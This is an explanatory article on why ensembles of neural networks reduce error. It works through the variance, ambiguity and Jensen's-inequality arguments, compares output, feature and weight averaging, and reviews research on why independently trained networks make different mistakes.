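# Why ensembles of neural networks work, and whether averaging their hidden features works too

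## What is an ensemble, and where can networks be combined?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of trained models, called its members, that all receive the same input. A simple rule, most often averaging, combines their answers into one. An ensemble of neural networks usually makes fewer mistakes than its individual members, and researchers have been using this fact since at least 1990. However, an ensemble of five networks requires storing and running all five. A newer idea is to combine the networks at one of their inner layers instead of combining their final answers, but it is much less clear whether this works as well.

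### A network as a chain of layers

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. For example, a network might sort photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Its input is a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. The first layer computes many different weighted sums of these numbers, applies a simple nonlinear rule to each sum (often replacing negative numbers with zero), and passes the results to the second layer, which does the same with its own weights. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer computes for a picture are called features or activations. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, define a feature as a function that turns an input into a single number, and a representation as a set of such functions.

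The last layer produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. If $h$ is the list of features from the last hidden layer, the logits are

$$z = Wh + b,$$

where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of offsets. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns logits into probabilities that add up to one: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. A network that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, skips this step and simply puts out a number.

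All the weights and offsets together are the network's parameters. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has about 23.5 million of them. Training is the search for parameter values that give a low loss, which is a number that measures how bad the predictions are on the training examples. For classification, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. A probability of 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. For predicting quantities, the usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Training starts from random parameters, computes the loss on a small batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on the next batch, many thousands of times.

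### Why two training runs give two networks

Training runs that use the same data and design still differ in their random starting values, the order of the examples, and the random crops and flips that programmers apply to training pictures for variety. Fixing all of these does not guarantee identical networks, because graphics processors also add some randomness, as *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) explains.

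Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much randomness in training affects the resulting networks. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one hundred times for each source of randomness. The runs had similar accuracy, about 90% with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a percentage point. But two networks from different runs gave different answers on 10.7% of the test pictures, and averaging the outputs of two raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. The source of the randomness hardly mattered, since varying only the starting values gave 10.7% disagreement and varying only the tiny rounding effects of the graphics library gave 10.5%.

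Summers and Dinneen then changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows and kept everything else the same. After three passes through the data, one of the two networks had 41% accuracy and the other had 31%. Both reached about 90% by the end of training, but they were still different networks. Over many runs, one-bit changes like this produced nearly as much variety as all the other sources together.

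Training amplifies small differences. Many parameter settings give a similarly low loss, and details that nobody chose determine which one a run reaches. How long this sensitivity lasts depends on the test. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, disturbed one copy once, and then trained both in exactly the same way. Disturbing a single weight early in training was enough to separate the copies, but doing so later was not. Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness going from a chosen point to the end of training, and found nearly the full variety even when it began after 50 of 500 passes. Both results can hold because the first test disturbs the network only once, while the second keeps adding randomness.

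### From voting trees to deep ensembles

Hansen and Salamon brought the idea to neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles* (1990). They used cross-validation (repeatedly testing on data held back from training) to choose a network's design, then showed that an ensemble of similar networks could reduce the remaining error.

Six years later the statistician Leo Breiman introduced a general method called bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. Each model trains on its own set of examples, drawn at random from the training set and put back after each draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some examples appear several times and others not at all. The models then vote on a class or average their numerical predictions. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) tested this mostly with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. With fifty trees, the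 error rate fell from 29.1% to 19.3% on one simulated problem, but only from 25.3% to 23.9% on a set of diabetes cases, perhaps because little further improvement was possible there. Breiman attributed the gain to instability, meaning that a small change in the data changes the model a lot. When a model is stable, bagging can make it slightly worse. He listed neural networks among the unstable methods, and the one-bit experiment suggests that they are extremely unstable.

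The version most common today is simpler. The "deep ensemble" of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, does without resampling. Every member trains on the whole data set, and only the random starting values and the order of the examples differ. If the $M$ members (five by default) give a class $y$ the probabilities $p_1(y)$ to $p_M(y)$ for some input, the ensemble's probability for that class is the plain mean

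$$\bar p(y)=\frac{p_1(y)+p_2(y)+\dots+p_M(y)}{M}.$$

Bagging made their results worse. A resampled set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks generally do better with more data. Their random starts also make the networks differ already, which Breiman had to use resampling to achieve.

### One picture, two networks

Suppose we give a picture of a cat to two networks, A and B, which have the same design but were trained separately. We can combine them in four places.

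The obvious place to combine networks is at the output. Suppose there are only three classes and the image shows a cat. Network A gives cat 0.40, dog 0.55 and truck 0.05, which is wrong, while network B gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Output averaging gives 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, so the combined prediction is "cat". Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax also works, and here gives cat a probability of 0.63. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that averaging logits instead of probabilities was crucial in its experiments, though the original deep ensembles averaged probabilities. Both methods work without any preparation because the first output is for "cat" in both networks.

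Output averaging also takes more computation and memory than the other options. In *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Thuy and Benoit (2024) built an ensemble of eight small networks to recognise industrial parts. It took eight times as long to train and evaluate as one network and used eight times the memory. It raised accuracy from 97.72% to 98.53%, which removed about a third of the errors. No further training is needed if the networks already exist, and members can run at the same time on separate processors, so the wait need not grow eightfold, although the total computation does.

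Feature averaging combines the networks earlier. The picture passes through the first layers of both, each produces a list of features at some hidden layer, and the average of the two lists goes on to the later, or downstream, layers. The two lists do not line up by themselves, since the seventeenth feature might have to do with fur in A and with wheels in B. Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* that the task fixes the meaning of a network's output but not of its hidden features. Shuffling the units of a hidden layer and reordering their connections to match gives a network that computes exactly the same function. The features therefore have to be translated before they are averaged, and Guijt and colleagues do this with a stitching layer, a small trained layer that turns one network's features into the other's.

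Concatenation avoids the translation by putting the two lists side by side, so two lists of 512 features become one of 1,024. A new layer then has to learn to use the longer list. Zhang and Bottou concatenated the last hidden layers of two ResNet-50s. This doubled the parameters from 23.5 million to 47 million and raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 75.58% to 77.57%. Ten networks, with 235 million parameters, reached 78.36%, so most of the gain came from the second network.

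At this last hidden layer, the three methods are close relatives. A linear classifier on the concatenated features computes

$$z = W_1 h_A + W_2 h_B + b.$$

If $W_1$ is half of the first network's final weights, $W_2$ is half of the second's, and $b$ is the mean of their offsets, the result is exactly the average of the two networks' logits. Concatenation therefore includes logit averaging as a special case, so the best classifier on the concatenated features can fit the training data at least as well, though it may do worse on new pictures. Averaging the features and then applying one shared final layer is the case where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are equal, so the same weights must work for both lists of features. These identities no longer hold if the networks are combined at an earlier layer, because nonlinear layers follow.

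Weight averaging combines networks before they process any picture. It averages each parameter in A with the corresponding parameter in B, producing one network that takes no more storage or compute than A alone. Morelli and Eckstein (2026) write in *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* that plain weight averaging gives good networks only in limited settings, such as when both networks are fine-tuned (trained further) from a common starting network. The average of independently trained networks is often useless, for the same reason that their raw features do not line up. As a compromise, Morelli and Eckstein propose merging only the most similar units and keeping the others separate. On handwritten digits, a partially merged network with about 1.45 times the parameters of one member came closer in accuracy to the full ensemble than to the fully merged network.

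Terms in this area can be misleading. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on language models, uses "model fusion" only for methods that build one new model that runs without the complete originals. This includes weight averaging but excludes output ensembles. In the survey, "representation-level fusion" means using features to build or repair that one model, not averaging two networks' features for each input picture.

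### One continuing network or two

There are two designs for feature averaging, and they behave differently enough that results for one don't necessarily hold for the other. The stitching layer $S_{B \to A}$ translates B's features into A's coordinates, and $t_A$ denotes A's downstream layers.

With one continuing network, the average goes through A's downstream layers only:

$$\text{output} = t_A\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left(h_A + S_{B \to A}h_B\right)\right).$$

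B stops at the junction, so the rest of it doesn't need to be stored. If the junction lies 60% of the way through the computation, running the pair takes about 1.6 times as much computation as running one network, plus the stitching layer. But any mistake that A's later layers make goes straight to the output, because there is no second prediction to offset it.

If both networks continue after the features are averaged, each receives an average in its own coordinates. Network B gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(h_B + S_{A \to B}h_A)$, both networks run to the end, and their outputs are averaged as well. Guijt and colleagues tested this design on medical images from separate sources. It takes as much computation as an ordinary ensemble, plus two stitching layers.

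If two continuing networks beat a single one, the whole gain may come from the second average, that of their outputs, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary ensemble of the same two networks. Also, if the two translations were perfect inverses of each other, both networks would receive the same information after the junction, only in different coordinates. Any mistake that survived the first average would then reach both of them.

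For two networks of equal size, with one network's cost as the unit, the options compare as follows.

| Way of combining | Running time | Parameters to store | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output averaging | 2 | 2 | None |
| Feature averaging, one continuing network | Between 1 and 2 | Between 1 and 2 | A stitching layer |
| Feature averaging, two continuing networks | Slightly over 2 | Slightly over 2 | Two stitching layers |
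| Concatenation at the last hidden layer | About 2 | About 2 | A new final layer |
| Weight averaging | 1 | 1 | None for the plain version |

Averaging features while still running both networks to the end saves little computation, so the reason to do it would have to be better answers. In an output ensemble, B's output can outweigh A's when A mistakes the cat for a dog, but by then the mistake has already passed through all of A's later layers. Guijt and colleagues suggest that combining networks earlier could help to correct such mistakes. For example, if A's first layers miss the shape of an ear and B's first layers detect it, averaging their features at that point might stop the mistake from spreading.

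## Why does averaging predictions reduce error?

If several networks err in different directions on the same input, averaging their outputs partly cancels the errors. A few lines of algebra prove this and show how much error remains no matter how many networks we add.

### How errors cancel

Suppose a network predicts one number, such as the price of a particular house. If we trained it many times with different random seeds, its predictions for that house would scatter around some long-run average. The variance, $s^2$, is the mean squared distance of the predictions from that average. It measures only the scatter, so a network that always predicts the same wrong price has a variance of zero.

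Now we train $M$ networks and average their predictions, $q_1$ to $q_M$, into $\bar q$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the members' variances plus the covariance of every pair, which measures how far two members stray in the same direction at the same time. If every pair has correlation $r$, each covariance is $rs^2$. There are $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ ordered pairs, and dividing the sum by $M$ divides its variance by $M^2$. So

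$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar q)=\frac{Ms^2+M(M-1)rs^2}{M^2}=rs^2+\frac{(1-r)s^2}{M}.$$

Adding members shrinks the part divided by $M$ but does not change $rs^2$. With $s^2=1$ and five members, the variance is 0.2 if the members are uncorrelated and 0.6 if their correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, the variance never falls below 0.5, however many members are added.

| Members | Variance at $r=0$ | Variance at $r=0.5$ | Variance at $r=0.9$ |
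|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The value of $r$ for a deep ensemble depends on what we treat as random. If the training data are fixed and only the random starting values and the order of the examples vary, the members are independent draws, so $r$ is zero and the variance falls towards zero as the ensemble grows. If we also imagine collecting a new training set for each ensemble, its members share the quirks of that set, so $r$ is positive and equals the share of the total variance that comes from the data. The remaining error is the same either way, because adding more networks trained on the same data set can't remove the mistakes caused by that data set.

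### The gain equals the disagreement

The variance formula is about averages over many imagined training runs. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby proved a simpler fact in 1994, the ambiguity decomposition, which holds for any set of predictions on any single input. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, take it as their starting point. If $y$ is the true value, then

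$$(\bar q-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M(q_i-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M(q_i-\bar q)^2.$$

In words, the ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread around the ensemble's prediction.

To prove it, split each member's error into two parts, $q_i-y=(q_i-\bar q)+(\bar q-y)$, and square it:

$$(q_i-y)^2=(q_i-\bar q)^2+2(q_i-\bar q)(\bar q-y)+(\bar q-y)^2.$$

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Moving the spread to the other side gives the result.

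Suppose the true value is 10 and three members predict 8, 11 and 13. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 9, which average 4.667. The ensemble predicts the mean, 10.667, and the members' predictions have a variance of 4.222 around it. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 4.667 − 4.222 = 0.444, which is lower than the best member's squared error of 1.

More disagreement among the members reduces the ensemble's error only if the members' average squared error rises by less than the spread does. If the members instead predicted 5, 11 and 16, the spread would rise from 4.222 to 20.222, and their average squared error would rise by the same amount, from 4.667 to 20.667. The ensemble would still predict 10.667, so its error would not change.

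Wood and colleagues saw this trade-off in networks that read handwritten digits. They compared ensembles of small networks (20 hidden units each) with ensembles of larger networks (100 each). The small networks disagreed more, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower loss because its members were much better individually.

When the candidates are about equally good, though, how much they disagree can determine which ones are worth including. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five language models, four general and one with extra training in forecasting, on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers tried all 101 combinations of five forecasts with no more than three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and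 one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

They then measured how much the team's score would fall without each model, if they could rearrange the rest. On a scale where constant 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since either could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but its forecasts were less like the others'. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals.

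### Why shared errors remain

Averaging cannot remove an error that all members have in common. Naonori Ueda and Ryohei Nakano made this explicit in 1996 by splitting the expected squared error into three parts:

$$\mathbb E[(\bar q-y)^2]=\underbrace{(\mathbb E[\bar q]-y)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\frac1M\,\overline{\text{var}}+\left(1-\frac1M\right)\overline{\text{cov}}.$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is an average over imagined training runs, $\overline{\text{var}}$ is the members' average variance, and $\overline{\text{cov}}$ is the average covariance between two different members. The bias, which some texts call the squared bias, is the error that remains after all the scatter has averaged out. If all members have variance $s^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the last two parts add up to the variance formula above. (If the labels themselves are noisy, the noise adds a further error that no model can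 remove.)

Suppose the true value is 10 and networks of a certain design predict 12 on average. An ensemble of these networks also predicts 12 on average. Adding members reduces the scatter around 12, but the squared bias stays at $(12-10)^2=4$. Such a bias can arise if the design is too simple for the task or if the training data contain a systematic mistake.

Mixing different designs can reduce the bias. Suppose the true value is 10, and one design predicts 12 on average while another predicts 9. Their squared biases are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. An equal mixture predicts 10.5 on average, so its squared bias is only 0.25. Wood and colleagues call the difference between 2.5 and 0.25 the disparity. They prove that it is zero when all members have the same design and training method, so an ordinary deep ensemble has the same bias as one of its networks. Under their definitions, this holds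 exactly for squared error, and also for other common losses if we choose the right kind of average.

Their experiment, which used bagging to combine decision trees that predict California house prices, shows the three parts. As they added trees, the average bias and average variance of a tree stayed the same, as expected, and the whole improvement came from increasing diversity. A single tree with at most eight levels of questions had a mean squared error of 0.47, and thirty of them combined had 0.35.

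Trees with no depth limit did better still, with an error of 0.30 when thirty were averaged. An unlimited tree has more variance but less bias, and averaging can remove variance. With thirty trees, bias made up about 0.28 of the 0.30 error. Models too erratic to use alone may therefore work well in an ensemble.

### Jensen's inequality

The ambiguity decomposition applies to squared error, but a more general argument covers any loss that is convex in the prediction. A straight line between two points on the graph of a convex loss never passes below the graph. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that classifiers are usually trained to minimize.

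For a convex loss $L$, Jensen's inequality states that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, write the consequence for ensembles in one line:

$$L(\bar q)\le\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^ML(q_i)\le\max_i L(q_i).$$

With two members, the average of their losses is the height of the midpoint of the straight line joining their points on the loss graph. The loss of their average prediction is the height of the graph directly below that midpoint, so it is no higher than the average loss. Repeating the argument extends it to any number of members, which need not be good, independent or of the same kind. However, the prediction must enter the loss directly, so the argument does not carry over to an average of hidden features, which passes through further layers first.

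The guarantee is only that the ensemble's error is no higher than the average of its members' errors, so the ensemble can still do worse than its best member. If the true value is 10 and the members predict 10, 13 and 13, the ensemble predicts 12. Its squared error is 4, which is better than the members' average of 6 but worse than the best member's 0. We would use that member alone if we knew in advance which one it was.

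*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* reports a case where weak members reduced accuracy. Its strong networks trained on 95% of a set of pictures and its weak ones on only 5%. Two strong networks together were more accurate than one strong and one weak. Larger ensembles were more accurate when they mixed strong and weak networks, perhaps because the weak networks received a second picture of the same kind of object, which gave the ensemble extra information.

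*Diversity over Scale* (2026) found a similar gap between the average and the best when it combined the work of five small language models in machine-learning competitions, where the models had to improve a starting program. The combined system's final program was 25.4% better than the average small model's in the median competition, but only 5.8% better than the best small model's, a difference that could easily be chance. Jensen's inequality does not apply to this system because it combines proposed programs, not predictions. But the practical benefit is much the same, since a user can roughly match the best model without knowing beforehand which one it is.

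### Averaging probabilities or logits

Cross-entropy is convex in both the probabilities and the logits, so by Jensen's inequality, averaging either one across networks gives a loss no higher than the networks' average loss. The size of the improvement depends on which one is averaged.

Averaging logits and applying the softmax amounts to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Let $G_c$ be the geometric mean for class $c$ and $Z$ the sum of these means over all classes. The ensemble then gives the right class, $y$, the probability $G_y/Z$, and its loss is

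$$-\ln\frac{G_y}{Z}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\bigl(-\ln p_i(y)\bigr)-(-\ln Z).$$

The sum on the right is the members' average loss, so the gain is $-\ln Z$. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and the ordinary means add up to one over all classes, so $Z$ is at most one and the gain is never negative. The gain also does not depend on which class is right. Wood and colleagues show that it equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, between the ensemble and its members. This average is the counterpart of the spread in Krogh and Vedelsby's formula.

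If we average probabilities instead, the gain is the logarithm of the ordinary mean divided by the geometric mean, taken at the right class only. This is also never negative, but it does depend on the answer. Networks A (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) and B (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) from the earlier cat example illustrate the difference:

| If the picture shows a | Average loss of the two networks | Loss with averaged probabilities | Loss with averaged logits |
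|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.570 | 0.511 | 0.468 |
| Dog | 1.247 | 1.050 | 1.145 |
| Truck | 2.996 | 2.996 | 2.894 |

Averaging logits lowers the loss by 0.102 in every row, while averaging probabilities lowers it by 0.059, 0.198 or 0, depending on the row. Neither method is always better, which fits the mixed findings of earlier comparisons that Wood and colleagues cite.

Confident members also have more influence on an average of logits than on an average of probabilities. Suppose two members give an event probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.835, while averaging the logits gives about 0.90. If the event happens, the log loss is 0.11 with logit averaging and 0.18 with probability averaging, compared with 2.27 and 1.80 if it doesn't. Logit averaging is better here only if the more confident member's confidence is justified.

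In the forecasting study, Aitchison and colleagues averaged probabilities and scored them with a logarithmic rule, but they explain the gain with a decomposition in which it depends only on how much the members disagree. For a logarithmic score, that decomposition requires averaging logits. When probabilities are averaged, the gain also depends on the outcome. Their ensembles are still guaranteed to score at least as well as their members do on average, and the special value of Grok 4 was measured directly, so it doesn't depend on the decomposition.

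### Does every extra member help?

Jensen's inequality directly compares an ensemble with its individual members. Mattei and Garreau also use it to compare an ensemble of six networks with ensembles of five. Leaving out each of the six networks in turn gives six ensembles of five, whose predictions average to the prediction of the full ensemble. By Jensen's inequality, the full ensemble's loss is then at most the average loss of the six smaller ones.

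If the loss is convex, removing a random member from an ensemble never lowers the loss on average. If the members are also exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, all ensembles of the same size have the same expected loss. Adding a member then never raises the expected loss, so six networks do at least as well in expectation as five. The members of deep ensembles and bagged trees are exchangeable. A particular sixth network may still raise the loss, because the result holds for the average over many possible networks.

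Without exchangeability, adding a member can increase the variance of the average, even if that member is as good as the others. For example, the average of two independent members with variance 1 has a variance of 0.5. Adding a copy of one of them gives its prediction two thirds of the weight and raises the variance to 0.556.

For squared error, the variance formula gives the size of each improvement. Going from $M-1$ to $M$ members lowers the expected error by

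$$\frac{(1-r)s^2}{M(M-1)}.$$

With $s^2=1$ and $r=0$, the second member lowers the error by 0.5, the fifth by 0.05 and the tenth by 0.011. Two members achieve half of the improvement possible with an unlimited ensemble, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. These fractions are the same for every $r$ below one, because a higher correlation shrinks every reduction by the same factor. This is why the second network so often brings most of the benefit.

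### When accuracy gets worse

Accuracy is not a convex measure, because a classifier's error jumps from 0 to 1 when another class overtakes the right one. Averaging can therefore improve the loss on an input and still make the answer wrong. For example, if three networks in a two-class problem assign the right class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05, two of them answer correctly. The average probability is 0.357, so the ensemble answers wrongly, even though its cross-entropy of 1.03 is lower than the members' average of 1.45.

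Majority voting shows the problem most clearly. Suppose three voters choose between two answers, each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

If $p$ is 0.8, this gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so the group is right 89.6% of the time. If $p$ is 0.4, it gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the group is right 35.2% of the time, less often than a single voter. With five voters, the figures are 94.2% and 31.7%. The Marquis de Condorcet studied such juries in 1785. He also noticed that ties cause trouble when the number of voters is even. Four voters who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority only 81.9% of the time. If a coin decides their ties, they are right 89.6% of the time, the same as three voters.

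Independent errors matter as much as accuracy. If three voters are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, the group is also right 80% of the time.

One might think that this is no danger for a network with an accuracy of 65%. But such a network is not 65% likely to be right on every picture. Suppose half of the pictures are easy, and a freshly trained network gets each of them right with probability 0.9. The other half are hard, with probability 0.4. Overall accuracy then develops like this as members vote:

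| Voters | Easy pictures | Hard pictures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

In this example, a small ensemble is slightly better than one network, and a very large one is much worse. The numbers are invented to make the effect visible. Ensembles of real networks usually gain accuracy because most members are right on most pictures.

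With more than two classes, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it is the most common answer. If 40% of networks would answer "cat", 30% "dog" and 30% "truck", a large enough ensemble will settle on "cat".

Mattei and Garreau prove a general version of this for averaged predictions. If the average over all possible members gives the right answer for an input, then beyond some size an ensemble makes fewer errors on that input as it grows. If the average gives the wrong answer, it makes more errors as it grows, although for more than two classes their proof requires the right class to have the lowest average score. Both results require some technical conditions, which plain yes-or-no votes don't meet because of the problem with ties.

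They tested the theory on small pictures of skin lesions, using 1,548 for training and 443 for testing. The task was to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from a harmless growth. Their ensemble required training only one network, which they ran many times, each time with a different random half of the units in some layers switched off, a method called dropout. As the number of runs grew, cross-entropy fell steadily, while overall accuracy had no clear trend. But when they separated the pictures by whether the prediction the ensemble approaches as it grows was right or wrong, accuracy rose on the first group and fell on the second, as the theory predicts.

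A second test used guesses from about 450 people per film, who had predicted the future audience scores, out of 100, of 20 films on the website Rotten Tomatoes. Mattei and Garreau averaged the guesses of random groups of up to 50 people. For the three films they discuss in detail, the squared error fell as the groups grew. They then used two losses that level off for large errors and are therefore not convex. Larger groups also did better on these losses for *Ghost in the Shell*, where the whole crowd's average was within 10 points of the true score, but worse for *John Wick 2* and *Beauty and the Beast*, where the crowd was further off.

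Disagreement is therefore not always useful under voting. In a two-class vote among three members, the majority outvotes a mistake if two members are right, but it outvotes the correct answer if only one is. Ludmila Kuncheva and Gavin Brown named these cases "good" and "bad" diversity in 2010. Wood and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong error, no method of combining members has a gain that we can compute from their answers without knowing the truth.

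### Do equal weights make sense?

These explanations attribute the benefit of equal averaging mainly to lower variance. But some models hardly change when we retrain them. A smoothing spline, which fits a smooth curve through noisy points, has little variance to remove. Fokoué (2025) argues in *A General Weighting Theory for Ensemble Learning* that ensembles of such stable models can still improve, provided the weights are unequal. The weights then bring the combined prediction closer to the truth on average.

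Unequal weights can reduce error by lowering bias, apart from any effect on variance. In the earlier example, one network design predicted 12 on average and another predicted 9, while the true value was 10. Equal weights gave an average prediction of 10.5, so the squared bias was 0.25. Putting one third of the weight on the first design and two thirds on the second makes the average prediction exactly 10, which removes the bias.

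However, Fokoué's main theorem does not establish the idea. Under the theorem, unequal weights give an improvement if they meet two conditions. First, the sum of their squares must be no larger than for equal weights, which is impossible for unequal weights that add up to one. Second, the weighted models must span a set of functions that comes closer to the truth than the set spanned with equal weights. No weights can meet this condition, because equal weights already span the largest possible set. Multiplying a model by a nonzero weight does not change which functions can be built from it. The paper's experiments on two simple curves favour unequal weights, but it reports no numerical results for them.

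*On Fibonacci Ensembles* (Fokoué, 2025), a companion paper, studies weights proportional to the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the two before it. For independent members with equal variance $s^2$, the variance of a weighted average is $s^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. With five members and $s^2=1$, this is 0.278 for Fibonacci weights and 0.2 for equal weights. With a hundred members, the values are 0.236 and 0.01. In a large ensemble, the last two members hold about 62% of the Fibonacci weight, so adding more members barely reduces the variance.

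Unequal weights can therefore beat equal weights only if they reduce bias enough to offset the extra variance. In Fokoué's experiments, this required the models to have a meaningful order, such as from simple to complex. Just rearranging the models changed the error by a factor of 2.5 to 15. On records of the Nile's flow, sunspots and sea temperatures, unequal weights helped where the order was informative and hurt where it was not. Requiring the weights to add up to one hurt even more, as older statistical methods without this restriction had errors 6 to 146 times smaller.

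The networks in a deep ensemble have no such order. They are far from stable, as the experiments with one-bit changes showed. They share one design and one data set and differ only by chance, so no member is better than another in expectation. If they also have the same variance $s^2$ and the same pairwise correlation $r$, the variance of a weighted average is $rs^2+(1-r)s^2\sum_i w_i^2$, which equal weights minimize.

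## Why do networks trained on the same data make different errors?

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the members disagree. The members of a deep ensemble have the same design and training data, and many of their mistakes coincide, but giving each member a different random start is enough to make a large share of their mistakes differ.

### Separate runs reach different functions

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, so different weights alone do not make an ensemble useful. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) therefore compared both weights and answers in *Deep Ensembles*. They trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 and saved copies at many points during each run. Copies from the same run had similar weights and gave similar answers. Networks from different random starts had almost unrelated weights, and their answers differed much more.

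Fort and colleagues also tried to get variety from one finished run with little extra compute. They moved its weights in random directions, switched off random units, or drew new weights from the range the run had covered late in training. The resulting networks still made predictions much like the original's, and at the same level of disagreement they were less accurate than networks from fresh runs. Separate runs also disagreed much more than networks derived from one run on photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in CIFAR-10. On a measure of disagreement that is zero for identical probabilities, five separate runs scored 0.384, five copies from one run scored 0.153, and one type of redrawn network scored only 0.034.

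Fort and colleagues found that the random starting values created more variety than the order of the training examples, though the order mattered more when each training step was larger. Summers and Dinneen found hardly any difference between the effects of different sources of randomness. Different training settings may explain the disagreement.

We can estimate how many errors two runs share. If two networks have accuracies $a$ and $a'$ on $C$ classes and their errors are independent, Fort and colleagues calculate that they disagree on a fraction

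$$a(1-a')+a'(1-a)+(1-a)(1-a')\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of the pictures. For two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, this is 18.9%. The networks of Summers and Dinneen had about that accuracy but disagreed on only 10.7%. For the numbers to fit, both networks must have been wrong on at least 4.6% of the pictures, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. So nearly half of one network's mistakes, or more, were also mistakes of the other.

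### Why resampling helps trees more than networks

Decision trees are usually grown without a random start, so bagging has to change the data to get different trees, and the variety is worth some loss of accuracy in each one. Deep networks already differ without bagging, so it adds little useful variety, yet it still leaves each network with only part of the data. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that methods like bagging, which trade the members' accuracy for diversity, harm deep ensembles more often than not.

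### The multi-view theory

It is still puzzling that a random start matters so much when all runs seem to learn equally well. Ten runs of one wide network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, all reached about 100% accuracy on the training pictures. Their mean accuracy on new pictures was 81.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points. Yet averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 84.7%.

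*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) reports this experiment and attributes the gain to a property of the data called "multi-view". Most objects can be recognised in several ways. Wheels, headlights or windows are each usually enough to identify a car, but some photographs show only one of them.

Their simplest example has two classes, each with two features. In 80% of the pictures, both features of the right class appear at full strength. In 10%, only the first appears, and in the other 10%, only the second. Every picture also contains a feature of the wrong class at a tenth of full strength, as when a headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

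Suppose cars have two features, wheels and windows, and a network happens to learn wheels first. Wheels alone identify 90% of the cars in the training set. Once the network classifies these cars confidently, their loss is close to zero, so they hardly change its weights. The remaining 10% show only windows. These pictures are too few for the network to learn what windows look like, so it memorises their accidental details instead. Its training accuracy reaches 100%, but its accuracy on new pictures is 90%, because the accidental details do not recur.

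A network's random starting weights determine which of a class's two features it learns. If the two are equally likely, an ensemble of $M$ networks covers both with probability $1-2^{1-M}$, which is 50% for two networks, 94% for five and 99.8% for ten. Averaging then gives the right answer because strong features outweigh faint ones. If five of ten networks have learned to detect windows, a car that shows only windows gets a total score of about 5 for "car" and at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 for the other class.

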